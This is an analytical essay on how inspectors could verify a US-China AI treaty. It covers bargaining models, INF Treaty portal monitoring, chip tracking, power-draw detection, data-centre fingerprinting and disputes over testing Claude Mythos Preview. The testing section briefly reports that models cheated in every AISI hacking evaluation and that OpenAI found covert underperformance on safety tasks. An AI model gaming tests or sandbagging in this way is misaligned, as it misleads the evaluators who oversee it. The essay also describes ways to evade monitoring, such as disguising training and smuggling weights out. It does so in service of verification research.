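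Coe and Vaynman also note that a third-party inspectorate could go wherever it needed to and report only whether the state was complying. This removes the trade-off in principle, but it works only if A believes that the inspectors would report a violation and B believes that none of them are spying for A. B would have reason to worry, because the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

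### Why denials and refusals prove little

Without inspectors, a state has only its rival's word about the rival's AI capabilities, and little reason to trust it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys something they could have shared. One of his answers is that each side knows its own strength better than the other does and has reasons to lie about it.

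Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War would give A 50 on average and B 30, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. Now suppose B secretly has an AI model that cuts A's chance of winning to 30 percent. War would give A 20 on average and B 60, so the acceptable splits give A between 20 and 40. No split falls in both ranges. B has a reason to claim it has the model even if it doesn't, so A has little reason to believe the claim, and A may demand too much and the two may end up fighting.

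In a dispute over a ban, B has the opposite incentive and would deny having the model whether or not it had it. Other governments therefore learn as little from its denial as from A's accusation.

Fearon's other answer is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. If B expects to be much stronger next year, it cannot credibly promise not to use that strength, and A may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both answers to superintelligence and argues that the second in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds it. A perfectly accurate inspection report would not solve this problem, and A might even conclude from it that it had to attack soon.

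*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that even inspectors who never make mistakes can do harm. In its model, A is a big power with advanced weapons and B is a small power that may try to acquire some. B doesn't know whether A is a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks if B is unarmed.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that A is a dove, a 20 percent chance that it is a hawk and a 30 percent chance that it is an opportunist. If inspectors show that B is unarmed, both hawks and opportunists attack, so B faces a 50 percent risk. If they show that B is armed, only hawks attack, and the risk falls to 20 percent. B therefore has a strong reason to arm. If B keeps inspectors out, some opportunists will hold back because they can't be sure B is unarmed. The risk might then be 35 percent whether or not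 B has weapons, so arming would no longer make an attack less likely. B may decide against spending money on weapons, which can leave A better off too.

In the model, inspection does harm only if B would arm once everyone could see that it was weak. The model also fits a small state facing a great power better than it fits the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and would not become defenceless if inspectors found that they had no banned AI model. Still, it shows that B's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of guilt, since an unarmed state may want to keep its enemies guessing. A's demand for inspection may also look threatening, because in one version of the model the governments that demand inspectors are the opportunists, who want to know whether they can safely attack.

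*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) connects shifts in power to wars that a state starts while still unsure whether its rival has a weapons programme. When a programme takes time to produce results, an enemy has a period in which it can attack first, and doing so may be rational despite that uncertainty. Suppose state A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that state B is training a banned model, that such a model would do A 100 units of harm, and that a war to prevent it would do A 15 units. A's expected harm from waiting is 20 units, which is more than the harm from war. A therefore attacks, even though it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the war is unnecessary.

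Even an imperfect inspection could prevent that war. If A believes that inspectors would find an existing programme half the time, a clean report lowers its estimate of the chance that B has one from 20 to 11 percent, and A prefers waiting to war. If A thinks they would find it only a quarter of the time, the same report lowers the estimate only to about 16 percent, and A still attacks. A's decision depends on how good it thinks the inspectors are, so their real ability may not matter if A suspects that an informant on their staff warns B of every visit.

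Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors in Iraq could not prove that no weapons programme existed. Coe and Vaynman disagree, arguing that permanent inspections could have been intrusive enough to satisfy the United States, and that an American-led team managed such a search after the invasion at a modest cost. But that team worked in an occupied country, and inspectors in an unoccupied great power would have far less access.

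### Inspectors at each other's gates

Supporters of direct checking have a strong precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From July 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket motor plant at Magna in Utah. Each side could station up to 30 people at the other's plant and watch the gates day and night for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history.

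The inspectors could not enter the plants. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. Soviet negotiators proposed letting the Americans weigh, measure and scan large wagons as they left the plant. These checks showed whether a banned missile was leaving without revealing how the Soviet Union made the permitted one.

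The Americans could also open eight canisters a year, chosen at random. Suppose 40 left the plant each year. If one held a banned missile, the inspectors had a 20 percent chance of opening it. If ten did, the chance of finding at least one was about 92 percent. Eight openings therefore made it very risky to cheat on a militarily useful scale, although a single violation could still go undetected.

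Both governments had reason to treat the inspectors decently because their own people were living in the other country. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, American commanders at Votkinsk often discussed the treatment of the Soviet team in Magna, Utah, with their hosts, and flew there to see it for themselves. Both sides began inspections without perfect equipment. The Soviet inspectors at Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the gates each week, initially worked with a tape measure and a fixed rod. The large scanner that Washington considered essential at Votkinsk was still not working after a year.

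Monitoring the exits works less well at a data centre than at a missile plant, because a missile can leave only on a large vehicle, while a trained model can leave over a cable or on a drive that fits in a pocket. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against objective standards, whereas AI researchers have no accepted method for showing in advance that a model will be harmful. The lack of such a method matters less if the treaty limits chips or the size of training runs.

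Researchers in China and the West are now working on similar arrangements for AI. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by 12 of them (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts by turning governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "No training run in this hall exceeded 10^26 operations between March and June" would be easier to check than "B does not train dangerous models", which is too vague. The paper discusses three complementary ways to check such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

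Oversight generally relies on people who examine records, test models or visit sites. Rival inspectors could do this in each other's data centres, as they did at the missile plants, but they would see a lot that the host wants to keep secret. Even companies in the same country find mutual testing hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

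Proof-based verification replaces some of that access with mathematics. A Lawfare essay explains that B could run agreed code on its private data and give A only the result, along with evidence that it had used the right code and data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such a proof covers only the computation that B submits, so it cannot show that B has no other data centre.

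With infrastructure-based verification, A and B would rely on equipment in or around the data centre. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* mentions network taps and power monitors, and the Oxford Martin School has considered a data centre that both sides have verified. Each side would need assurance that the other had not rigged the equipment. It might help if they built it together. Shih and colleagues discuss how to advance research that both sides trust.

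The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. Shih and colleagues are more cautious about AI, writing that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Presenting the three approaches as complementary also doesn't mean rejecting an inspectorate, since international staff could use the same proofs and meters.

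### When two verifiers disagree

At Votkinsk and Magna, each inspection report had two originals, one for each party, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes. Disagreements went to a Special Verification Commission, whose only members were the two governments. It could resolve practical questions about scanners and procedures but had no neutral member to decide who was right.

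Nobody could settle the last dispute under the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and Russia denied it. By then the right to monitor the gates of missile plants had expired. The United States told Russia which companies had developed and produced the missile and its launcher, Russia's own name for the launcher's chassis, and where the tests had taken place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia replied by accusing the United States of violations, including one involving American launchers in Romania.

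In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's launcher and container and said that its range was 480 kilometres, just below the INF Treaty's limit. American officials did not attend. They could not have learned the missile's range by looking at a parked launcher, just as inspectors could not learn what a model can do by looking at a rack of chips. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty* records that the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew.

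America's NATO allies had publicly backed its accusation in December 2018. They may have seen convincing intelligence, but they also depended on the United States for their defence. A government outside the alliance heard two incompatible accounts and had no inspectors of its own. An international report on the missile's fuel capacity and test flights might have helped such a government decide which account to believe. It is much less clear that Russia would have given inspectors that information, or that either great power would have changed its policy.

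Mutual verification works better when the two sides agree. If A's own inspectors clear B, other states can find that more convincing than a clean report from an inspectorate, because A had a strong reason to look for a violation. If A's inspectors accuse B and B's experts contradict them, other states still don't know whom to believe. A and B could publish their cryptographic proofs so that anyone could check them, but the proofs would not settle a charge about an undeclared site.

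The technical literature leaves part of this problem open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. It also doesn't cover what happens after a violation is detected, which is when A and B would start arguing over what to believe.

Either side can also stop cooperating. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. A state can expel international inspectors too, but doing so offends every member of the treaty, not just its rival. Whether that would deter a great power is uncertain.

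### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and opponents of an inspectorate disagree on four questions, and history and technical research can partly answer them.

1. **Can anyone establish the facts?** Neutral and rival inspectors would need many of the same instruments. If a meter can show what chips did without exposing military secrets, either arrangement becomes easier. If no such meter works, B will have good reason to keep both kinds of inspector out.
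2. **Have inspectors been right when a great power contradicted them, and did other governments believe them?** A good record would weaken the claim that states should trust only their own agencies. But an inspectorate can be right and still fail to stop a war, or convince most governments and still face a veto.
3. **What happens when the evidence does not decide?** O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* objects to treating a violation as simply "detected" or "not detected", because evidence comes in degrees. Rival verifiers can each read unclear evidence in their own favour. An inspectorate can report how uncertain it is, but then both sides may quote the half of the report that suits them.
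4. **Does independence last?** An inspectorate needs money, staff and intelligence from the same governments that it may have to contradict. If a great power can starve it of funds or place spies on its teams, its finding may deserve no more trust than the great power's own.

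## Can inspectors establish what a state is training?

Inspectors could start counting a state's AI chips with existing methods, but they can't yet reliably tell what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into four parts. Inspectors have to show that the computing a state declares really took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that the state has no other data centres. A state that wants to cheat will pick the part that inspectors check least well, so strong checks on declared sites do little good if nobody looks for hidden ones. To establish that the declared computing obeyed the rules, inspectors may have to test the finished model, which raises problems of its own. The other three parts mainly require them to find the chips and account for their computing time.

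### Counting chips at the factory

An inspector at a chip factory would see how many AI chips leave it, their serial numbers and the buyers' names. Only a few factories would need inspecting, because TSMC dominates both the making of advanced chips and the packaging that joins them to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that kind of memory. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that no state could currently hide a factory for the most advanced chips, because such a plant is too large and complex. Inspectors could therefore get a good total for new chips by counting them at the known factories, including those in China.

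Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly sampled chips, from manufacture until destruction, rather than follow every chip. Suppose State B has secretly moved 3 percent of its chips to an undeclared site. If inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random from the factories' lists and ask to see those chips, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If B has moved only 0.3 percent, they need 1,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed is about the same whether B has ten thousand chips or a million. Because B could claim that a missing chip had broken, the records have to cover scrapped chips too.

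According to *How to Catch a GPU*, public data identify the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips already sold worldwide. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, but around a million might remain unaccounted for.

Factory counts could begin as soon as governments and chipmakers agreed to them. Many of the factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and which is not a UN member, so admitting inspectors would take diplomacy. The count would prove how many chips each buyer received, but not where those chips are now.

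### Finding the chips in declared data centres

At a declared data centre, inspectors would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the factories' lists and install cameras to show whether any chips leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that such inspections could start immediately because they need access rather than new technology. They advise inspectors to concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to spot, and several small ones can work together as one.

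Inspectors counting the chips in a building may miss those in a hall they don't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their design plans, partly during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes.

Inspectors might one day be able to check a chip's location remotely. Servers in known places would send the chip a message and time its signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. B might prefer this to inspections because it would reveal only roughly where each chip was. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret signing key could send its replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors could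 rely on this method.

### Six layers of evidence about what the chips did

To find out how B used its chips, inspectors could draw on six kinds of evidence, which Baker and colleagues call layers.

| Layer | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Signed records of the code and data that each chip processed | Security flaws, and manufacturers that one side distrusts |
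| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Difficult engineering, especially for taps close to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat and other physical signs | Imprecise estimates of the work done |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, informants and hacked files | Third parties can't easily check it |

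The chips themselves could provide the most detail. If a chip ran only approved system software, that software could sign a record of everything the chip did. But A would have to trust the chips in B's data centres, some of which B may have made itself. Such features are also hard to secure. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

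Taps and sensors are separate from the chips, so engineers can add them to existing data centres and both sides can examine them. Their evidence is less precise because they observe the chips only from outside.

The last three layers depend at least partly on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of similar size would need many people to keep quiet. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in private and offer rewards for reports. B could respond by using a small team that it vets and keeps under surveillance, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

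Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people would be the quickest to set up. They expect a determined state could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on many open problems.

They also describe the six layers as largely independent, and argue that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. Suppose each layer had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation. If the layers were fully independent, the chance of all six missing it would be under 2 percent. But a small, loyal team would defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants all at once. If those three layers always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would be about 6 percent. National intelligence also can't settle the disagreement between A and B, because it is the evidence in dispute.

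### Fingerprints and a shared data centre

The Oxford Martin School has described how B could show that it had followed the rules without revealing its code or data to A. The scheme combines monitoring hardware in B's data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified:

1. As B's chips work, the monitoring hardware turns their code and data into short strings of characters, which work like fingerprints. Nobody can reconstruct the data from a fingerprint, but B can't later substitute different data without the mismatch showing.
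2. The inspectors keep the fingerprints, and B keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later select some fingerprints, and B sends the matching data to the shared data centre. Both sides have inspected this building and guard it together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints and run tests that may include secret ones from the inspectors.
5. Only the results leave the building.

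The monitoring could use security features that some AI chips already have, or new devices in the data centre's network. Using existing features would be faster but would rely on the chips' own security. The Oxford Martin School's report concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could do so after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that AI will keep needing less compute and that militaries will use it for secret work. The five years start only when governments commit money and people.

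Researchers have since worked out parts of the scheme in more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would fingerprint all data passing in either direction through the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. B would worry that the gateway was secretly sending B's data to A, so a splitter on the outgoing optical fibre would give B a copy of everything the inspectors received. B could then check that they were getting only fingerprints. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wanted auditors to certify that monitoring devices had no back doors. This design makes such certification less necessary because neither side has to trust the other's processors.

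The inspectors would check only a random sample of the records. If a share p of them is false and the inspectors check k, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the chance of catching B is 96 percent if 0.1 percent of the records are false, but only 27 percent if 0.01 percent are. Falsifying fewer records therefore lowers B's risk of being caught, although it also hides less computing.

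Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a perfect gateway would monitor only what entered and left the data centre. B could train a banned model inside and try to get it out hidden in the ordinary answers it sends to customers. In the worst-case estimate for a very large data centre, a one-terabyte model could leave this way in under three days.

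Repeating some of the work in the shared data centre would make such smuggling harder, because altered answers would not match the repeated ones. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have had to tolerate small mismatches, which leave room for hidden data. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that a repeated run can match the original exactly, even without identical chips, if the operator has recorded enough about how it ran the model. This result applies to running a model rather than training it.

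### Telling a fault from a cheat

A data centre will sometimes fail these checks even when its operators are honest. During one of Meta's training runs, unexpected interruptions occurred about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a state with a million chips would have about 480 interruptions a day, and any of them could leave a gap in the records.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for a similar system, discusses this problem. A state that wants to look innocent must avoid being caught even once, which favours the inspectors. But the inspected state has less to fear if it can blame every mismatch on a faulty component, and the agreement will soon collapse if the other state treats every fault as cheating. The proposal cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. It calls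 for tests that show which false alarms are common, and for a procedure, agreed in advance, that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could escalate in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site in question, then demanding more intrusive checks, and finally requiring B to pause the data centre. These steps do not guarantee an answer, but if B has agreed to them beforehand, it will find it harder to dismiss the investigation as harassment.

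### What power meters can reveal

Training leaves a pattern in a data centre's power use. The chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again, often about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

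They then simulated eight ways to disguise training. The best disguise hid it in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. No one has yet tried the method on a real facility, and other work with a regular rhythm can trigger false alarms. The false-alarm rate for a day's monitoring was 0.1 percent, which across 1,000 data centres would mean about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If each alarm took ten inspectors two weeks to investigate, following them all up would occupy about 170 inspectors full time.

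*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor on a real chip. A sensor clamped around the chip's power supply first recorded the current while the chip ran the work its operator had declared. Software then checked for departures from that recording. It detected all 188 short bouts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours without hidden training. At that rate a million chips would produce about 2.7 million false alarms a day, but inspectors could ignore most of them by waiting until many chips raised alarms together, as they would in a large training run. The bigger weakness is that if the operator corrupts the initial recording, the monitor may miss hidden training and show no sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

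Power readings are more useful for identifying training than for measuring the amount of computing. The energy a chip needs for each operation depends partly on settings the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. When they assumed that inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the amount that could stay hidden fell to 5.9 percent of capacity.

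If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, they can still check that it is switched off. As a fallback, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires AI hardware to stay off if nobody can verify its use well enough. Inspectors or approved devices keep checking that it is off. This needs little new technology, but at $2 per chip-hour, a million idle chips would cost their owners $48 million a day.

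### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites are the best-developed tool for finding data centres that a state has not declared. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place at such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hotel or hospital, and an installation of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below.

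Electricity records, which B controls, can narrow the search but rarely identify a site. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills can use as much power just as steadily.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If B were trying to hide one, inspectors could not entirely rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger sites in that range would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite pictures and searches of suspicious buildings as supplements to the six layers.

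A search can confirm A's accusation but not refute it. If inspectors find 50,000 undeclared chips at the address A named, B has broken its duty to declare them, whatever they were computing. If they find an empty warehouse, A can reply that B moved the chips or that the address was wrong.

### Why absence is harder to prove

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it would have to account for every place, team and machine that could have produced it. The Oxford Martin School calls this an asymmetric burden of proof and describes three ways to reduce it. Inspectors can test the specific claims in a state's declarations. They can also look for gaps and contradictions in those declarations. Finally, because a state has only so many chips, the more chip time inspectors can account for, the less remains for secret work.

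Suppose B has declared 1,000,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they can do about 3.5 × 10^27 operations. If inspectors account for 97 percent of this capacity, the rest equals the work of 30,000 chips:

30,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 10^26 operations

If they account for 99.7 percent, the work of only 3,000 chips remains unaccounted for, or about 10^25 operations. But suppose B also has 100,000 chips that nobody counted. Those can perform another 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

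| What inspectors have missed | Possible hidden operations in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 0.3 percent of declared capacity | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 percent of declared capacity | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 uncounted chips | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 0.3 percent and the uncounted chips | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 percent and the uncounted chips | 4.5 × 10^26 |

Once B has uncounted chips, better monitoring at its declared sites makes little difference. Raising the share of computing monitored at those sites from 97 to 99.7 percent lowers B's total unmonitored computing by only a fifth. Inspectors would gain more by finding a third of the uncounted chips.

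These figures are hard to compare with the largest training runs because developers often keep the size of those runs secret. Baker and colleagues wrote that in early 2025 the most advanced development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. At the speed assumed here, 100,000 chips running for 100 days perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations. B's uncounted chips could therefore have matched a leading run of that time, though the leading runs of late 2026 are probably larger. Even the smallest amount in the table, 10^25 operations, is three times what DeepSeek used to train V3.

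Whether such a gap matters depends on the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* found four proposals that set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. With a limit of 10^27, inspectors who had missed both 3 percent of declared capacity and the 100,000 chips could still truthfully say that B could not have exceeded it in 100 days, but they could no longer say so after about 220 days. With a limit of 10^24, they would have to account for all but about 290 of B's chips to rule out a violation within 100 days, which no existing method comes close to doing.

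The figures are upper limits. Unexplained chip time may result from breakdowns or poor records, and B could use it for one large run only if those chips could work together. If B also had to disguise the training from power meters, each chip would do less training. With the overhead that Kimpson and colleagues measured in small-scale tests, 10^26 hidden operations would achieve only as much as about 3 to 5 × 10^25 undisguised ones.

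An inspectorate could publish such an upper limit instead of declaring only that it had found no violation. Anyone could then check the arithmetic, and A and B could argue about a narrower question, such as whether the 100,000 uncounted chips exist. The total number of chips is the weakest part of the calculation because B could have smuggled chips in or made them in secret. The Oxford Martin School notes, however, that a state has limited resources, and that money and engineers committed to declared production are not available for secret production.

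### What weakens the accounts

Armed forces are the most likely to refuse inspection, because it can reveal targets to a rival. If B exempted 5 percent of its chips for military use, those 50,000 chips could do about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, and inspectors would have to count all of that as possible training. The Oxford Martin School suggests exploring sealed data centres in containers that an army could move to secret locations. Monitoring equipment would report what the chips did without revealing where they were. No such system exists, and detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would be even harder to verify. The School rates the prospects for verifying those rules as very limited today and still limited after five years of work.

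Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google has already done with Gemini. If 100,000 chips were split evenly across twenty sites, each site would use about 5 megawatts, half the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They propose limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips at declared sites. A group of 128 chips, for example, could keep a connection fast enough to send text answers to customers but too slow to exchange the updates that training requires. These limits would not apply to sites that B had not declared.

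Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If that amount halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in a little over three years. Inspectors would then have to account for 97 percent of B's capacity to know as much about whether it could have trained that model as they would today by accounting for 70 percent. A treaty could lower its limit each year, but *How to Catch a GPU* expects the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limit falls. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system can hold back a given capability forever. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can match those models.

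B could also avoid a large training run by training an existing model further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty limits such training to 10^23 operations. About 29 chips could perform that many operations in 100 days, and satellites would not detect so few chips.

Finally, a limit on training does not cover the computing B uses to run models. Many newer models do better on hard problems when given more computing time, so B could get more out of a permitted model by running it on more chips. Inspectors might confirm that every chip was running an approved model and still not know what B was using it for. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats the secret use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. To catch it, inspectors would have to examine people's requests to the model, which may include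 B's military and commercial secrets.

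## Can inspectors establish what an AI model can do?

Accounting for chips and their computing time sets an upper limit on how large a model State B could have trained, but it doesn't show what the model can do. If the agreement bans dangerous abilities, or if inspectors find an undeclared model and other governments want to know how much it matters, someone has to test the model. Government laboratories can already prove that a model has a particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer network. Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder, and the laboratories can't prove either if they can't run the model.

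### What a capability finding needs

Suppose inspectors report that B's model can break into a well-defended company network. B could dispute that they tested the right model, that the test was fair, that they gave the model a realistic amount of help and computing time, or that this ability counts as dangerous. If the report clears B instead, A could dispute the same four points. The treaty would have to settle as many of them as possible before anyone makes an accusation.

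B could hand over an older or weaker version of its model. If monitoring hardware had recorded a fingerprint of the weights while B was running the model, inspectors could check the files they received against it. Without such a record, they would not know whether B had given them the model it was running.

Even when inspectors test the right model on a fixed set of tasks, its score depends on the setup, which includes the software that gives the model its task and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If a treaty banned models that score above 90 percent, this one would be illegal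 when tested with the adapted setup but legal when tested with the standard one. The standard setup is better for comparing developers, but the adapted score is probably the better guide to danger, because a state that wanted to use a model for attacks would build the best setup it could.

Testers also count success differently. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of about fifteen hacking tests by the research group Epoch AI, shows that the British government averages the results of single attempts, while OpenAI on one test reports how often at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would score 10 percent by the first method and about 72 percent (1 − 0.9^12) by the second. The higher score is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but not if defenders would stop the attack after one failure.

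Testers also decide how much computing the model may use. Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the usual caps changed how capable models appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. It also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If a model reaches the goal through a flaw in the test, its score may be too high, so testers have to read the record of what it did. Scores can also understate what a model can do, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). This matters under a ban because the accused state would want a low score.

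### The argument about Claude Mythos Preview

Experts can disagree about a model even when its maker cooperates. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk needing urgent action. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model, and that it wasn't clear what part people had played in its results. The podcaster Wiblin published an alarmed video about the model a few days after its release, but his later *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* put the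 odds of this at "50/50".

Part of the disagreement arose because people were discussing different models. Epoch AI explains that some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, while others used a much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the best models, which all scored near the maximum. Later, harder tests showed a clear gap between GPT-5.5 and the April version.

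AISI's results show how such confusion can arise. It tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the two models as roughly equal. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* later reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version is a very small sample. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and succeeded in nine of their 20 attempts, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five.

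Critics and supporters also failed to distinguish finding unknown flaws in software from writing code that exploits known ones. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Records of serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so companies may have found more mainly because they were searching more. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox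 browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers.

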